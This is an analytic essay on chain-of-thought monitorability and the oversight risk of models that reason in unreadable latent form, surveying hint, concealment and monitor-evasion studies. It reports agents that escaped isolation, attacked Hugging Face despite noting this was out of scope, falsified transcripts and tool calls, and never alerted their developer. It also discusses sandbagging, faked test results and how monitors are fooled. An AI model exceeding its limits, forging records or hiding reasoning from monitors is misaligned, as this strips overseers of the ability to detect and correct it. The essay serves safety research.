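The Hugging Face attack suggests a more direct way that unreadable reasoning could undermine action monitoring. According to Greenblatt, the agents took a strong interest in tampering with their own transcripts and faked tool calls, the records of which commands an agent ran and what came back. He argues that agents capable of extensive latent reasoning could have used this trick to build an elaborate false account of events without revealing the scheme in their reasoning or earlier actions. A monitor that checks actions would then be relying on forged records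 and might report no problem, so losing readable reasoning would weaken both reasoning and action monitoring.

Some safeguards avoid most of this problem because they don't depend on working out what a model intends. An agent without an account's password can't log in to it, however the agent reasons, and a network with no outside connection limits an agent that thinks in numbers as much as one that thinks in English. Safeguards like these are the best part of the layers argument. But customers pay for agents that can log in and get things done, so these limits become expensive when a developer applies them widely.

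### Testing and restricting a less readable model

A developer can release a model with unreadable reasoning in stages. OpenAI described such a plan for Astra's cybersecurity skills, saying it would limit the most advanced capabilities to a group of testers at first and widen access later. It also said it had added monitoring that could stop unauthorised activity. A developer could treat low readability the same way, by giving the model narrow tasks and few permissions until the model had a track record.

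OpenAI also believes, based on retrospective tests, that the safeguards already in its products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, ordinary safeguards would have stopped one of the most serious cases so far, which supports the view that the loss could be managed. But OpenAI was judging its own safeguards against an attack whose details it already knew, and a new attack would be less familiar.

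The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also taking part in an internal evaluation, where those product safeguards weren't protecting anyone, and limits on release would have come too late. Developers would have to restrict a less readable model from the time it first gets access to tools, during training and testing. That is also when they most want to see what it can do without restrictions.

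Tests before release can show that a model fails at a dangerous task when it isn't allowed to write anything down, which is the first half of the safety argument that Schulz describes. But this result is reassuring only if the model was trying, because a model that failed on purpose would get the same score. Readable reasoning is one way to tell the difference.

### Reading activations instead

The dispute would mostly disappear if researchers could read activations as easily as text, and there are early signs of progress. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) found that how well they could detect a model's reliance on a hint depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether it reasoned in words. This may not hold for larger models or more complex behavior, because the models they tested had about a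 billion parameters and using a hint takes far less reasoning than planning an escape.

Another reason to be careful with that result is that the models may barely use their hidden reasoning. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* examined CODI, one of the designs that Ferreira and his colleagues used, and another called Coconut. It found that the models often didn't need their latent steps to produce their answers. Such models may be easy to monitor because they have little hidden reasoning to check. A more capable model trained to depend on its latent steps could be much harder to monitor.

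AI systems may speed this work up. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his collaborators claimed that Astra had determined, from a small model's weights alone, that the model was trained to play the video game Pong. Astra also fixed a known fault in a small language model by editing its weights. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times in *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* that Astra could probably do this only because its training included earlier experiments by people. The models it examined were thousands of times smaller than Astra, and researchers are still far from fully understanding leading models. The tools are improving, but the argument that the loss could be managed holds only if they improve faster than readability declines.

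### Time and competition

Much of the case depends on timing. A developer with two years' warning could build activation monitors, check them against a chain of thought that was still readable, and then decide how much unreadable reasoning to allow. If it instead switched designs to match a rival, it would have to do the same work after losing the text it needed for comparison.

The pressure to switch depends on what a company gains, and estimates vary widely. Kahn reports studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing, at a time when business customers are complaining about their AI bills. Companies also have a motive to switch because hidden reasoning is harder for competitors to copy by training on a model's output. But Raschka describes a September 2026 study, SMELT, that compared looped and ordinary models with the same computing per token,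 size and memory. It estimated that looped models need 6.8% to 18% less computing to train to the same accuracy at predicting text. The two sets of numbers measure different things, and neither comes from a model of Astra's size. If the true gain is nearer the lower estimate, companies would lose fairly little by waiting for better tools.

*On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, by a policy researcher, asks technical researchers to estimate this number precisely, because it determines how hard it would be for companies to hold back together. The author remains undecided about policies to preserve readable reasoning, because they seem worth pursuing but the risk that they backfire "does seem real".

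Kokotajlo has asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability, with "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will. People who think the loss is manageable have as much reason to want this standard as people who think it would be a disaster. A company's promise to withhold scaling becomes harder to keep the further its rivals get ahead, and a shared limit would make it easier.

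## The case that readable reasoning never gave much protection

People who fear losing readable reasoning and people who think the loss would be manageable mostly agree that overseers can learn something useful from the chain of thought (CoT). Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, doubts this. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) urges researchers to stop treating the text as a record of thought. It calls the text "intermediate tokens", a name that implies nothing about what the text means. If this view is right, developers would lose very little by giving up readable reasoning.

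### Why the text might not be a record

Plain reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, so it strengthens any text that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not that text is a sound derivation. Kambhampati and colleagues speculate that the reasoning text works like an addition to the prompt, which the model has learned to write because it then answers better. Such an addition needn't make sense to people. Attackers, for example, can get chatbots to break their rules by adding gibberish to a request. On this view, the reasoning text looks like human reasoning only because the model learned to write from human texts.

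DeepSeek's researchers were impressed when their R1 model wrote "aha" in the middle of a problem, as if it had just realised something. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that nothing inside the model changed at that moment, and that its next forward pass simply had one more token to read. That is a good reason not to treat "aha" as a sign of insight, but a weaker reason to dismiss the written steps. The four-layer toy model described earlier couldn't have finished its sum without "27", even though that was also just one more token.

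Their better evidence comes from models they trained to solve mazes by first writing out the log of A*, a standard search method, and then the path. A program can check such a log exactly, and these checks showed only a loose link between a valid log and a correct path, especially on mazes unlike those in training. They then trained other models on swapped logs, pairing each maze with the log of a different one. These models did as well as the first ones or better. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped logs, which suggests that consistent logs mattered more than meaningful ones.

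People may also be poor judges of written reasoning. In another of the group's studies, the R1 reasoning that most improved a smaller model was also the hardest for people to interpret. In a third, people who couldn't check an answer were more likely to accept a wrong one when they saw reasoning beside it.

Kambhampati and colleagues claim that if the text does mean what it appears to mean, this may be a coincidence that further training on final answers could remove. They exempt tool calls, because those have to make sense outside the model.

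### The grade-school mathematics study

Kambhampati also helped run a test on ordinary word problems. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used a program that generates grade-school problems and specifies exactly which quantities each step of a solution should use. They trained small models, about the size of GPT-2, on correct, minimal written solutions to problems of up to 15 operations. They then tested the models on problems of up to 23 operations, with 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty.

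In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut), each salt marsh has three more manatees than each manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The task is to count the organs in the marsh, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23 so the numbers stay small. A valid solution works out that there are 21 manatees with 21 glands each, adds the 21 glands to the 18 ilea, and multiplies by the number of manatees. A model that adds the number of manatees to the ilea, instead of the number of glands, gets the right answer through an invalid step because both numbers are 21.

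The share of correct answers that came with invalid steps was 0.5% at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20, and 31.6% at 23. Just over half of the invalid solutions at 23 operations contained no error of form or arithmetic, so a reader would have had to compare them with the problem to find the fault.

Many of the faults behind the 31.6% figure look like harmless mistakes in the working, so the figure doesn't show that the models reached their answers by some hidden route. At 23 operations it covers 750 solutions, and in 377 of them the fault was a step that used the wrong quantity. In 234 of those 377, the wrong quantity happened to give the right value, as with the manatees. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero cancelled the error. Most of the other solutions were so malformed that the checking program couldn't parse them, so they tell us less.

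Including the wrong answers makes the text look more useful. At 23 operations, the answer was correct in 1,626 of 1,735 cases with valid steps (94%) and in 750 of 2,361 cases with invalid steps (32%). The validity of the steps alone would therefore have predicted fairly well whether the answer was right. But checking validity would have required the exact structure of the problem, which nobody has for an agent at work on a company's network.

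The team also damaged the training solutions on purpose. In some versions they scrambled the words of the opening sentences, and in another they paired each problem with the solution to a different problem.

| Written steps in training | Accuracy, 1–15 operations | Accuracy, 15 operations | Accuracy, 23 operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 60.1% |
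| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 27.8% |
| Taken from another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 17.7% |

A model that writes the solution to a different problem and still gets 82% of its answers right sounds like strong evidence against reading the text. But the model that wrote no steps got 88%. Most problems in that column were short enough to solve without any working, so the borrowed steps were a ritual that didn't help. At 15 operations, where a model does need its working, borrowed steps left it at 20% and valid ones took it to 99%. (Always answering zero scores about 15%.)

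The result for scrambled openings is harder to dismiss. With the first 30% of the sentences scrambled, none of the model's solutions passed the check, yet at 15 operations the model scored 75%, three times its score with no steps. Some of that gain must come from the readable sentences that follow, and the model may also have worked out the first few values without using the written steps. Still, the result doesn't rule out that a model could use text that people can't follow. A monitor would at least notice that the text was scrambled, whereas it could miss a wrong quantity in a tidy solution.

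Puduppully and colleagues also found that what earlier researchers took for planning was partly a habit copied from the training data. Those researchers had noticed that models trained on these problems compute only what the question requires. When the team trained a model on solutions that computed every quantity, the share of its solutions with no unnecessary step fell from 99.9% to 40% on 15-operation problems. The team also tested the original model on problems in which only the question had been changed. Among its correct answers to 20-operation problems, the share with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, mostly because the model kept computing towards the quantity in the old question. The team thinks investigators make a similar assumption when they read agents' motives from transcripts, as METR, an AI evaluation group, and Redwood Research did after the Hugging Face attack. The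 METR and Redwood report described an agent that considered sacrificing its own success for the good of the group.

Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying their numbers directly to leading models. They didn't measure whether the text reflected the models' internal computation, or how well a safety monitor reading it would perform. Their results still give reason to worry about unfamiliar tasks, because the text became less reliable as the problems grew harder than those in training, even though nobody had rewarded the models for hiding anything. A monitor that works well on routine coding may therefore do worse on an agent's first serious attempt at sabotage.

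### One premise, two conclusions

Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that safety shouldn't rest on the reasoning text. Where a decision matters, they want an independent party or program to verify the decision itself. They also think that making the text readable can reduce accuracy. An early version of R1 mixed English and Chinese, and when DeepSeek retrained it to write more readable text, its accuracy fell. Dropping the readability requirement would let developers train models to use whatever intermediate steps work best, including lists of numbers that don't correspond to any word. Kambhampati and colleagues see this latent reasoning, which others fear, as a possible improvement.

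An anonymous reader wrote in a comment on a blog post about Astra, "If you want security, stop the model from *doing* things it shouldn't do." The comment carries no authority, but if permissions and outside checks provide all the protection, as it implies they should, then losing readable reasoning changes little.

This advice works best where someone can check the result. A program can confirm that a path leads out of a maze, but confirming that 50,000 lines of new code contain no hidden way in for an attacker is much harder, and code can pass every test and still have one. Kambhampati and colleagues themselves note that people want these models for answers they don't already know and may be unable to verify. An overseer would most want other evidence in those cases, even if it were weak.

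Someone could accept the same premise and be more alarmed, because if readable reasoning never gave much protection, today's agents already work with less supervision than their developers think. Exame describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hint.

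Both conclusions can follow from the earlier invented example. If overseers miss 60% of dangerous attempts with or without the text, losing the text adds nothing to the risk, but the risk is already 0.6% instead of 0.2%. So someone who doubts that CoT gave much protection can be calm about Astra's architecture only if they worry more about earlier models or trust other safeguards to reduce the 60% miss rate.

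### If monitoring would fail anyway

Some people value readable reasoning now but doubt that it would help against far more capable systems. Korbak and colleagues called CoT monitoring a medium-term measure that might not work on a superintelligent system. Such a system could do more of its planning without writing anything, and it would probably infer that someone reads what it writes. In a 2026 experiment that Puduppully and colleagues cite, models trained only on documents describing a monitor learned to leave their misbehaviour out of the CoT. Any public paper about CoT monitoring could become such a training document. A system much better than its overseers at predicting what looks innocent could then write a harmless account of a harmful plan, so reading its reasoning would not protect against the systems most able to do irreversible damage.

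If so, readable reasoning will eventually stop giving protection, and abandoning it early loses only the protection it would have given until then. That could still matter a great deal, because developers will probably use the models of that period to build and test the next ones. A monitor that catches one of these models sabotaging safety research is useful even if it would fail against the model's successor. The argument for indifference holds only if models become able to evade monitors before they become able to do serious harm.

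### What a monitor needs from the text

The main reply to the sceptics is that a monitor can use an incomplete or inaccurate record of the model's reasoning, as long as the text helps predict what the model will do. If an agent writes that it will delete the access logs before the audit, its overseers should stop it, even if the text leaves out much of the reasoning behind the plan.

Whether the text will contain such a sentence depends on what the model uses the text for. A manager might like a job applicant within the first minute and write down reasons for hiring her afterwards. He would have hired her without the notes, and they may leave out the real reason. But someone splitting a restaurant bill among nine people who ordered different things, with a discount on the wine, needs to write down the figures to reach the answer. Anyone looking over his shoulder can see what he is doing before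 he asks for money.

Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied this distinction to monitoring in a 2025 paper. Many results that make the text look untrustworthy, including the experiments with hints, involve decisions that need little or no written reasoning. According to Puduppully and colleagues, Emmons's team found that models struggle to evade monitors on tasks that do require it. The swapped solutions fit this account, since they barely affected the model's accuracy on problems of up to four operations but ruined it on long ones.

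Puduppully and colleagues answer that text a model needs can still be wrong, so a monitor may be reading an invalid derivation. That matters more to someone checking whether an answer is correct than to someone looking for dangerous plans. The man with the receipt may forget the discount, but he is still obviously splitting a bill. Similarly, an agent that miscalculates how much disk space it needs to copy itself has still revealed that it means to copy itself. This defense of monitoring assumes that needed reasoning stays readable when a model has a reason to hide it, which researchers have to test separately.

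In an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue for keeping the reasoning text, which they describe as a window for spotting scheming and deception. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of large language models, reaches a similar position. He had already drawn on Kambhampati's criticisms of reasoning text in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM. When news of Astra's design broke, Marcus again accepted in *Red Alert* (2026) that CoT monitoring is imperfect, but he called it "a slender thread" and thought it dangerous to give up for what might be a small gain in performance. Two days later, in *Pause OpenAI, now* (2026), he described it as "not especially reliable, but better than nothing".

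Readable reasoning doesn't always help a monitor. In the simulated security test described earlier, a monitor did worse when it saw the reasoning as well as the actions. But a developer could run one monitor on the actions alone and another on both, and investigate whenever either raises an alarm. In that test, the two together would have missed no more than the 19% of violations missed by the monitor that saw only the actions, though they would have raised more false alarms.

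## How much misbehaviour readable reasoning reveals

In the invented example from the first section, overseers who could read a model's chain of thought (CoT) missed 20% of dangerous attempts. The case for fearing the loss of readable reasoning depends on the real miss rate being fairly low. Sceptics think it is so high that there is little to lose. Nobody can measure it directly, because nobody has a large sample of models trying in earnest to escape or sabotage their developers. Researchers have instead measured stand-ins, such as whether a model admits to using a hint, or whether a monitor can tell what changed a model's decision. Since July 2026 they have also had one large real incident to study.

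### Hints in exam questions

In an April 2025 Anthropic experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now long out of date. Those rates were low, but they may have been an improvement on earlier models. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models mention such hints significantly more often than models that don't reason before answering.

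*Lie to Me* (2026) ran the same kind of test on newer models with five types of hint. The average rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.8% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 74.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek R1 scored 66.6%, far above the 39% Anthropic had found. If both teams tested the same version of R1, the gap must come from the choice of hints, questions and judge rather than progress in the model, so we can learn little about a model in general from a single percentage in one of these tests.

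How often models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on its type. Averaged across models, they acknowledged 73.8% of hints in a category called "grader" and 72.9% of "unethical" ones, but only 34.2% of those that relied on pressure to be consistent. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 96.4% of the grader hints and 24.2% of those that invited it to flatter the user. This is mildly encouraging for safety, because it is more important to catch a model exploiting its grader than one agreeing with someone. Even so, models failed to mention about a quarter of the grader and unethical hints, which should have looked the most suspicious.

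### How OpenAI scores monitorability

OpenAI has tried to replace isolated experiments with a broad set of tests, described in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) by Guan and colleagues. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), by Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, explains that these tests are of three kinds. Influence tests change a detail of the prompt and check whether it affected the answer. Process tests check whether the model took a given step, such as applying a particular theorem. Outcome tests check the result, for example whether the model cheated on a coding task.

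Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, put the overall g-mean² for OpenAI's tests at roughly 0.7 to 0.8. That score is the share of misbehaviour caught multiplied by the share of harmless behaviour left unflagged. Neither share can exceed one, so at face value the monitor missed at most 20% to 30% of misbehaviour. If it did equally well on both counts, it missed 11% to 16% of misbehaviour and flagged the same share of harmless behaviour. A company running thousands of agents would struggle to investigate that many false alarms, and making the monitor less sensitive would cause it to miss more misbehaviour.

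The influence tests can overstate how much a monitor catches because they assume the hint affected as few answers as possible. Suppose a model chooses answer B in 40% of runs without a hint and in 80% of runs with one. The hint must have influenced at least half of the B answers in the second group, since only 40 of the 80 would be expected without it. If the CoT acknowledges the hint in 40% of those B answers, the test divides 40% by the minimum of 50% and scores the monitor as catching 80% of the influence. But the hint may have influenced every B answer, in which case the monitor missed 60% of them. Bürger and colleagues use the same minimum in their own work because no one can yet tell which individual answers a hint affected.

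OpenAI reports that reading a model's chain of thought is far more effective at revealing misbehaviour than watching its actions alone. This is consistent with OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), in which one model caught another cheating on coding tasks by reading its reasoning. In his talk *The Importance and Fragility of CoT Monitorability*, Bowen Baker of OpenAI extends the claim to models in training and in use, but the talk's abstract gives no figures.

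Guan and colleagues also found that longer reasoning tends to be easier to monitor, perhaps because a model that writes more has more chances to reveal misbehaviour. But in a small side experiment, Duzan and Cooper Stickland tested successive versions of an open model, OLMo, as it learned to cheat for reward during reinforcement learning, and the monitor's detection rate fell as training went on. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) likewise reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

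Two other measures give favourable results for today's models. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a language model grade whether a person could follow a CoT and whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Several leading models did well on hard problems. The second measure is how well a model can change its written reasoning on request, for instance by avoiding certain words. Shivam reports in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* that an OpenAI-led team gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks of this kind, and success rates ranged from 0.1% to about 15.4%.

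Current models mostly write out their reasoning in full and are bad at disguising it when asked. Neither finding covers a model that leaves something out unprompted.

### Influences nobody tells the model to hide

Most tests of chain-of-thought monitoring tell the model to do something secret, or give it an obvious reason to. Duzan and Cooper Stickland wrote each test item in two versions to see whether such prompts make monitoring look better than it is. One version mentions an irrelevant detail in passing, such as criticism of how an airline treats its workers. In the other, the user orders the model to act on the same detail and hide that it did.

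The experiment used seven reasoning models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-4.7, Grok 3 Mini and gpt-oss-120b. The tasks were everyday choices between two options, ratings of things such as essays and job applicants, very hard exam questions, and coding jobs in which the model could pick its own software library. In the exam questions, the detail was that the correct answers to the worked examples were all in a telling position. A monitor based on GPT-5 then read the chain of thought. It was told exactly which detail to look for, which is more help than a real monitor would get, but not whether the model's answer had changed.

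The table gives the share of changed answers in which the monitor noticed the influence.

| Task | Model ordered to act on the detail and hide it | Detail mentioned in passing | In passing, with a developer's instruction to set such details aside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday choices | 62% | 16% | 5% |
| Ratings | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Hard exam questions | 60% | 5% for six models, 75% for Grok 3 Mini | Not tested |
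| Choice of software library | 94% | 93% | 57% |

The order to keep quiet backfired, because the models tended to repeat it in their reasoning. A passing remark gave them no such order to repeat, but it still reversed between 31% and 53% of each model's decisions in the everyday choices. The last column is more worrying for developers. A company might well tell its model to concentrate on price and convenience and ignore gossip about an airline. On the everyday choices, that instruction barely reduced the influence but removed almost all the evidence of it.

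Stronger pressure to hide could also defeat the monitor. When the researchers added this pressure to the direct order, detection fell to 52% on the choices, 17% on the ratings, 49% on the exam questions and 69% on the coding jobs. For Opus 4.5, detection on the coding jobs fell from 100% to zero.

Considering an airline's labour record is very different from plotting an escape, and a model can do it without writing out its reasoning. Duzan and Cooper Stickland therefore made the detail harder to use. The model now had to trace a chain of companies, scattered through the prompt, from the airline to a contractor that had withheld overtime pay, instead of reading directly that the airline had mistreated its staff. On the everyday choices, detection rose from 12% to 51%. (The baseline is 12% rather than 16% because only some of the details could be turned into chains.) Detection rose from 6%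 to 76% for Opus 4.5 but only from 31% to 33% for Grok 3 Mini.

This supports the view that models reveal more when they need to reason in writing, but a monitor that knew what to look for still missed about half the cases. The advantage could also shrink if models can do harder tasks without written reasoning. In the test, most models needed it once the chain had six links, whereas Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 didn't need it until the chain had fifteen.

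The figures for Claude are uncertain for two reasons. First, Anthropic gives outside users only a summary of the model's reasoning, so the monitor may have missed influences that the full text would have revealed. Anthropic's own staff could presumably detect more. Second, the monitor was a language model, which agreed with human readers in 88.3% of the 120 cases they checked.

It is hard to say which column best represents a model with a dangerous aim of its own. Such a model would have no order to repeat, because nobody would have told it to hide anything. But unlike a model that has merely absorbed a remark about an airline, it would know it had something to hide. Duzan and Cooper Stickland argue that the models in this field's experiments have no real reason to deceive and are acting out deception under instruction.

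### When the reasoning is needed and the monitor still fails

In October 2026, Bürger and colleagues found cases where a model couldn't reach an answer without writing, yet its CoT didn't disclose what mattered to the answer. They were testing the usual defence of CoT monitoring, that it fails mainly where the model doesn't need the text. On that view, the CoT should disclose what mattered whenever the model does need it.

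They count the CoT as necessary if the model, when made to answer at once without it, gives the answer in question a probability below 1%. This rules out cases where the model had already settled on the answer and wrote a justification afterwards. Hint experiments fail this test because a model can copy a suggested answer without reasoning.

The researchers needed tasks with many possible answers, so that lucky guesses would be rare. One task was to sort patients' records into ten thyroid conditions using 22 pieces of information. To test whether a piece of information mattered, they deleted the sentence containing it and compared how often the model diagnosed correctly with and without it, using at least 1,000 chains of thought for each version of a record. In a hypothetical example, the model is right 50% of the time with the patient's sex in the record and 40.5% of the time without it.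 The patient's sex must then have contributed to at least 9.5 of every 50 correct diagnoses, or 19%.

For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the average minimum was 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for an entry labelled "query on thyroxine". The model almost never treated either as a reason in its CoT. The researchers didn't count a bare mention as a reason, since models often begin by restating the whole record. They found similar failures for sex and age on a second medical task.

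Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model needed its CoT for something else, such as interpreting the laboratory values, and added the patient's sex only at the last moment, in a single forward pass. They took reasoning that the model had written without the attribute, stopped it where the answer had settled, and then inserted the attribute. This moved the answer by about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore seems to have worked through the written reasoning, as a slight bias spread over many steps. Similarly, someone who likes a builder might round each item down a little when costing a job. He would need all his written working to reach the total, but none of it would mention that he likes the builder.

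Bürger and colleagues expect the CoT to become monitorable when the misbehaviour itself requires many consecutive steps of thought. They think this was the case in the 2025 experiments by Emmons and colleagues, where monitoring worked almost perfectly. An agent planning to copy itself to an outside server would probably have to reason about the copying for pages. But a model that needs a long CoT for a hard programming task may take only a moment to decide to fake the test results. A model might also slant a piece of safety research through dozens of small judgements about which result to trust, with no step devoted to sabotage.

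That last case is conjecture. Bürger and colleagues studied only harmless behaviour, in models of at most 31 billion parameters, none of which had any reason to conceal a patient's sex. A model would also get full marks on their score if it listed every fact in the record as an influence. Their study refutes the general rule that reasoning a model needs will also be revealing, but it didn't measure how often a monitor would miss a plan.

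### What the Hugging Face logs revealed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents on a set of hacking exercises, some of which were accidentally impossible to solve. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI let two METR employees and Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' unedited reasoning, as well as more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. They published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

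The reasoning showed that agents recognised the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway. One noted that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", then decided to carry on because its peers were doing it, as Axios reports in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Only a handful of agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

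The text also helped to explain why the agents broke in. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the automated scorer worked, whereas someone who saw only the break-in might have supposed that they wanted to steal the answers to their exercises. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check whether they had solved each exercise in the intended way, and a false belief like that is difficult to reconstruct from a list of commands.

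The CoT doesn't deserve all the credit for this, because the agents' messages to each other were also readable and would have exposed the coordination on their own. We therefore can't tell from the incident how much the investigators would have learned from messages and actions without the private reasoning. The records were also imperfect. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some falsified entries, though all the falsification they saw was small in scale.

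David Rein of METR thinks present models still seem relatively bad at concealing misbehaviour, since recent incidents left significant evidence in reasoning and logs (*AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, 2026). He also argues that developers should treat everything an agent writes as untrusted and protect the systems that record it as critical to security.

### Would a live monitor have stopped the attack?

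According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the agents hacked through a series of systems for two months before they reached Hugging Face, and nobody realised what they were doing. Readable reasoning did not protect against this while no one acted on it.

Based on tests it ran after the incident, OpenAI thinks the safeguards in its products would have prevented it. METR and Redwood neither confirmed nor rejected this. The agreed scope of their work did not include OpenAI's planned fixes or checking OpenAI's own report, and they looked mainly at a single week.

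The large number of agents would have helped a monitor. The average detection rate for a passing remark in the everyday choices was 16% when the developer had added no instruction. A monitor with that chance of noticing each agent would miss all of the first ten only about 17% of the time if its failures were unrelated, and it would almost certainly catch at least one of 700. Failures are never quite unrelated, since a monitor that accepts one agent's excuse may accept the same one from others. Still, reasoning this open should have alerted a monitor early.

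An alarm then has to lead to action. Rein points to a later case in which an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. In July, more than 50 agents found the shared message board within a few hours of the first message. Live monitoring as fast as in the later case might have caught the group while it was still small, and long before the attack, which began three days later. It isn't clear from OpenAI's account how much the CoT contributed to the later alarm.

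OpenAI also doesn't monitor everything. In October, METR estimated that the company's monitoring system could cover only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

### Monitors that believe what they read

No person could have read the Hugging Face transcripts in the time available. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking, and found it unreliable. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), they said they hadn't noticed it lying but weren't confident they would have. Wijk told reporters that the AI analysis's main fault was being "very credulous", because the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed it.

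The same weakness may explain the UK AISI test described earlier, in which a monitor's misses rose from 19% to 51% when it could see the CoT. The monitor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was checking the records of GPT-6 Astra, and AISI warns that models of the same family can share blind spots, according to Exame. AISI had little choice of monitor because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning. AISI says this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. A monitor from another company might have been less easily persuaded.

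Exame also mentions experiments with the opposite result, in which reading the CoT exposed problems that a monitor of actions had missed. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. In such cases, little in the actions contradicts an innocent explanation.

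### Putting numbers on the missed attempts

The 20% miss rate in the invented example is consistent with OpenAI's own tests, where the monitor, taking the results at face value, missed at most 20% to 30% of cases. For models told to conceal an influence, Duzan and Cooper Stickland's results imply miss rates of 6% to 40%, or 31% to 83% under the stronger pressure. When nobody mentions concealment but the model has to reason its way to the influence, the miss rate is 49% on everyday choices. For a slight bias spread through a long CoT, as in the thyroid diagnoses, it is close to 100%. A single value for this term would have to average over very different kinds of misbehaviour, and nobody knows how common each kind is.

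Gaps in coverage raise the miss rate further. If the monitor checks 75% to 94% of traffic and misses 20% of the attempts there, it misses 25% to 40% of all attempts, assuming that attempts are no more common in unmonitored traffic. But an unmonitored agent goes unnoticed whether or not its reasoning is readable. If the miss rate without readable reasoning is 60% in monitored traffic, it is 62% to 70% overall, so the difference that readable reasoning makes falls from 40 points to between 30 and 38. With the other invented numbers unchanged, losing the text now adds 0.3 to 0.38 percentage points of risk instead of 0.4, though the starting risk is higher.

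The CoT can be valuable even when overseers who read it miss many cases. An overseer who sees only which airline a model booked has almost no chance of telling that a remark about overtime pay decided the choice, so catching 51% of such cases by reading the CoT is a large gain. If the same rates held for dangerous attempts, reading the CoT would cut misses from nearly 100% to 49%, and losing it would add about 0.5 points, more than in the original example. For attacks as visible as the one on Hugging Face, a good monitor of actions might catch most attempts without the CoT, and losing it would do less harm to detection than to understanding what happened.

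To estimate the gap, researchers have to run the same monitor on the same cases with and without the CoT, at the same false-alarm rate. Of these results, the AISI comparison comes closest to that design, and its monitor did 32 points worse with the CoT than without it. In the formula, that would mean readable reasoning adds 0.32 points of risk. The result is a reason for care in how monitors use the CoT, but it is a poor estimate of the CoT's value, because the number of records is unknown, Exame's account includes no false-alarm rate, and the monitor was closely related to the model it was watching.

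Models also behave differently in tests. In a November 2026 study that Exame describes, six OpenAI models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions examined from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A model that suspects a test may reveal less than usual, or may openly describe sabotage because it thinks the sabotage is part of the exercise, so it is unknown whether tests understate or overstate how much misbehaviour readable reasoning reveals in real use.

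For plans that require long, deliberate reasoning by a model no better at concealment than today's, a miss rate of around 20% seems defensible, provided someone runs a monitor and responds to it. For subtle influences on a model's judgement, a miss rate well over half seems more likely. In the gravest scenario, a model has a long, dangerous plan and its own reasons to hide it. These experiments tested those features only separately, if at all. Duzan and Cooper Stickland propose building such models by training the misaligned aim into their weights, then measuring how much their reasoning reveals.

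## How much a model can work out without writing it down

A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought (CoT) can catch a plan only if some of the planning appears in the text. It would miss an attack that the model worked out entirely between one written word and the next. Researchers can assess how close today's models are to doing this by calculating how many dependent steps a design allows before the model has to produce text, and by testing what a model can do when it may write only its answer. Both kinds of evidence became much more important in September 2026, when a news report claimed that OpenAI's Astra runs some of its layers more than once for each token.

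### Counting the steps

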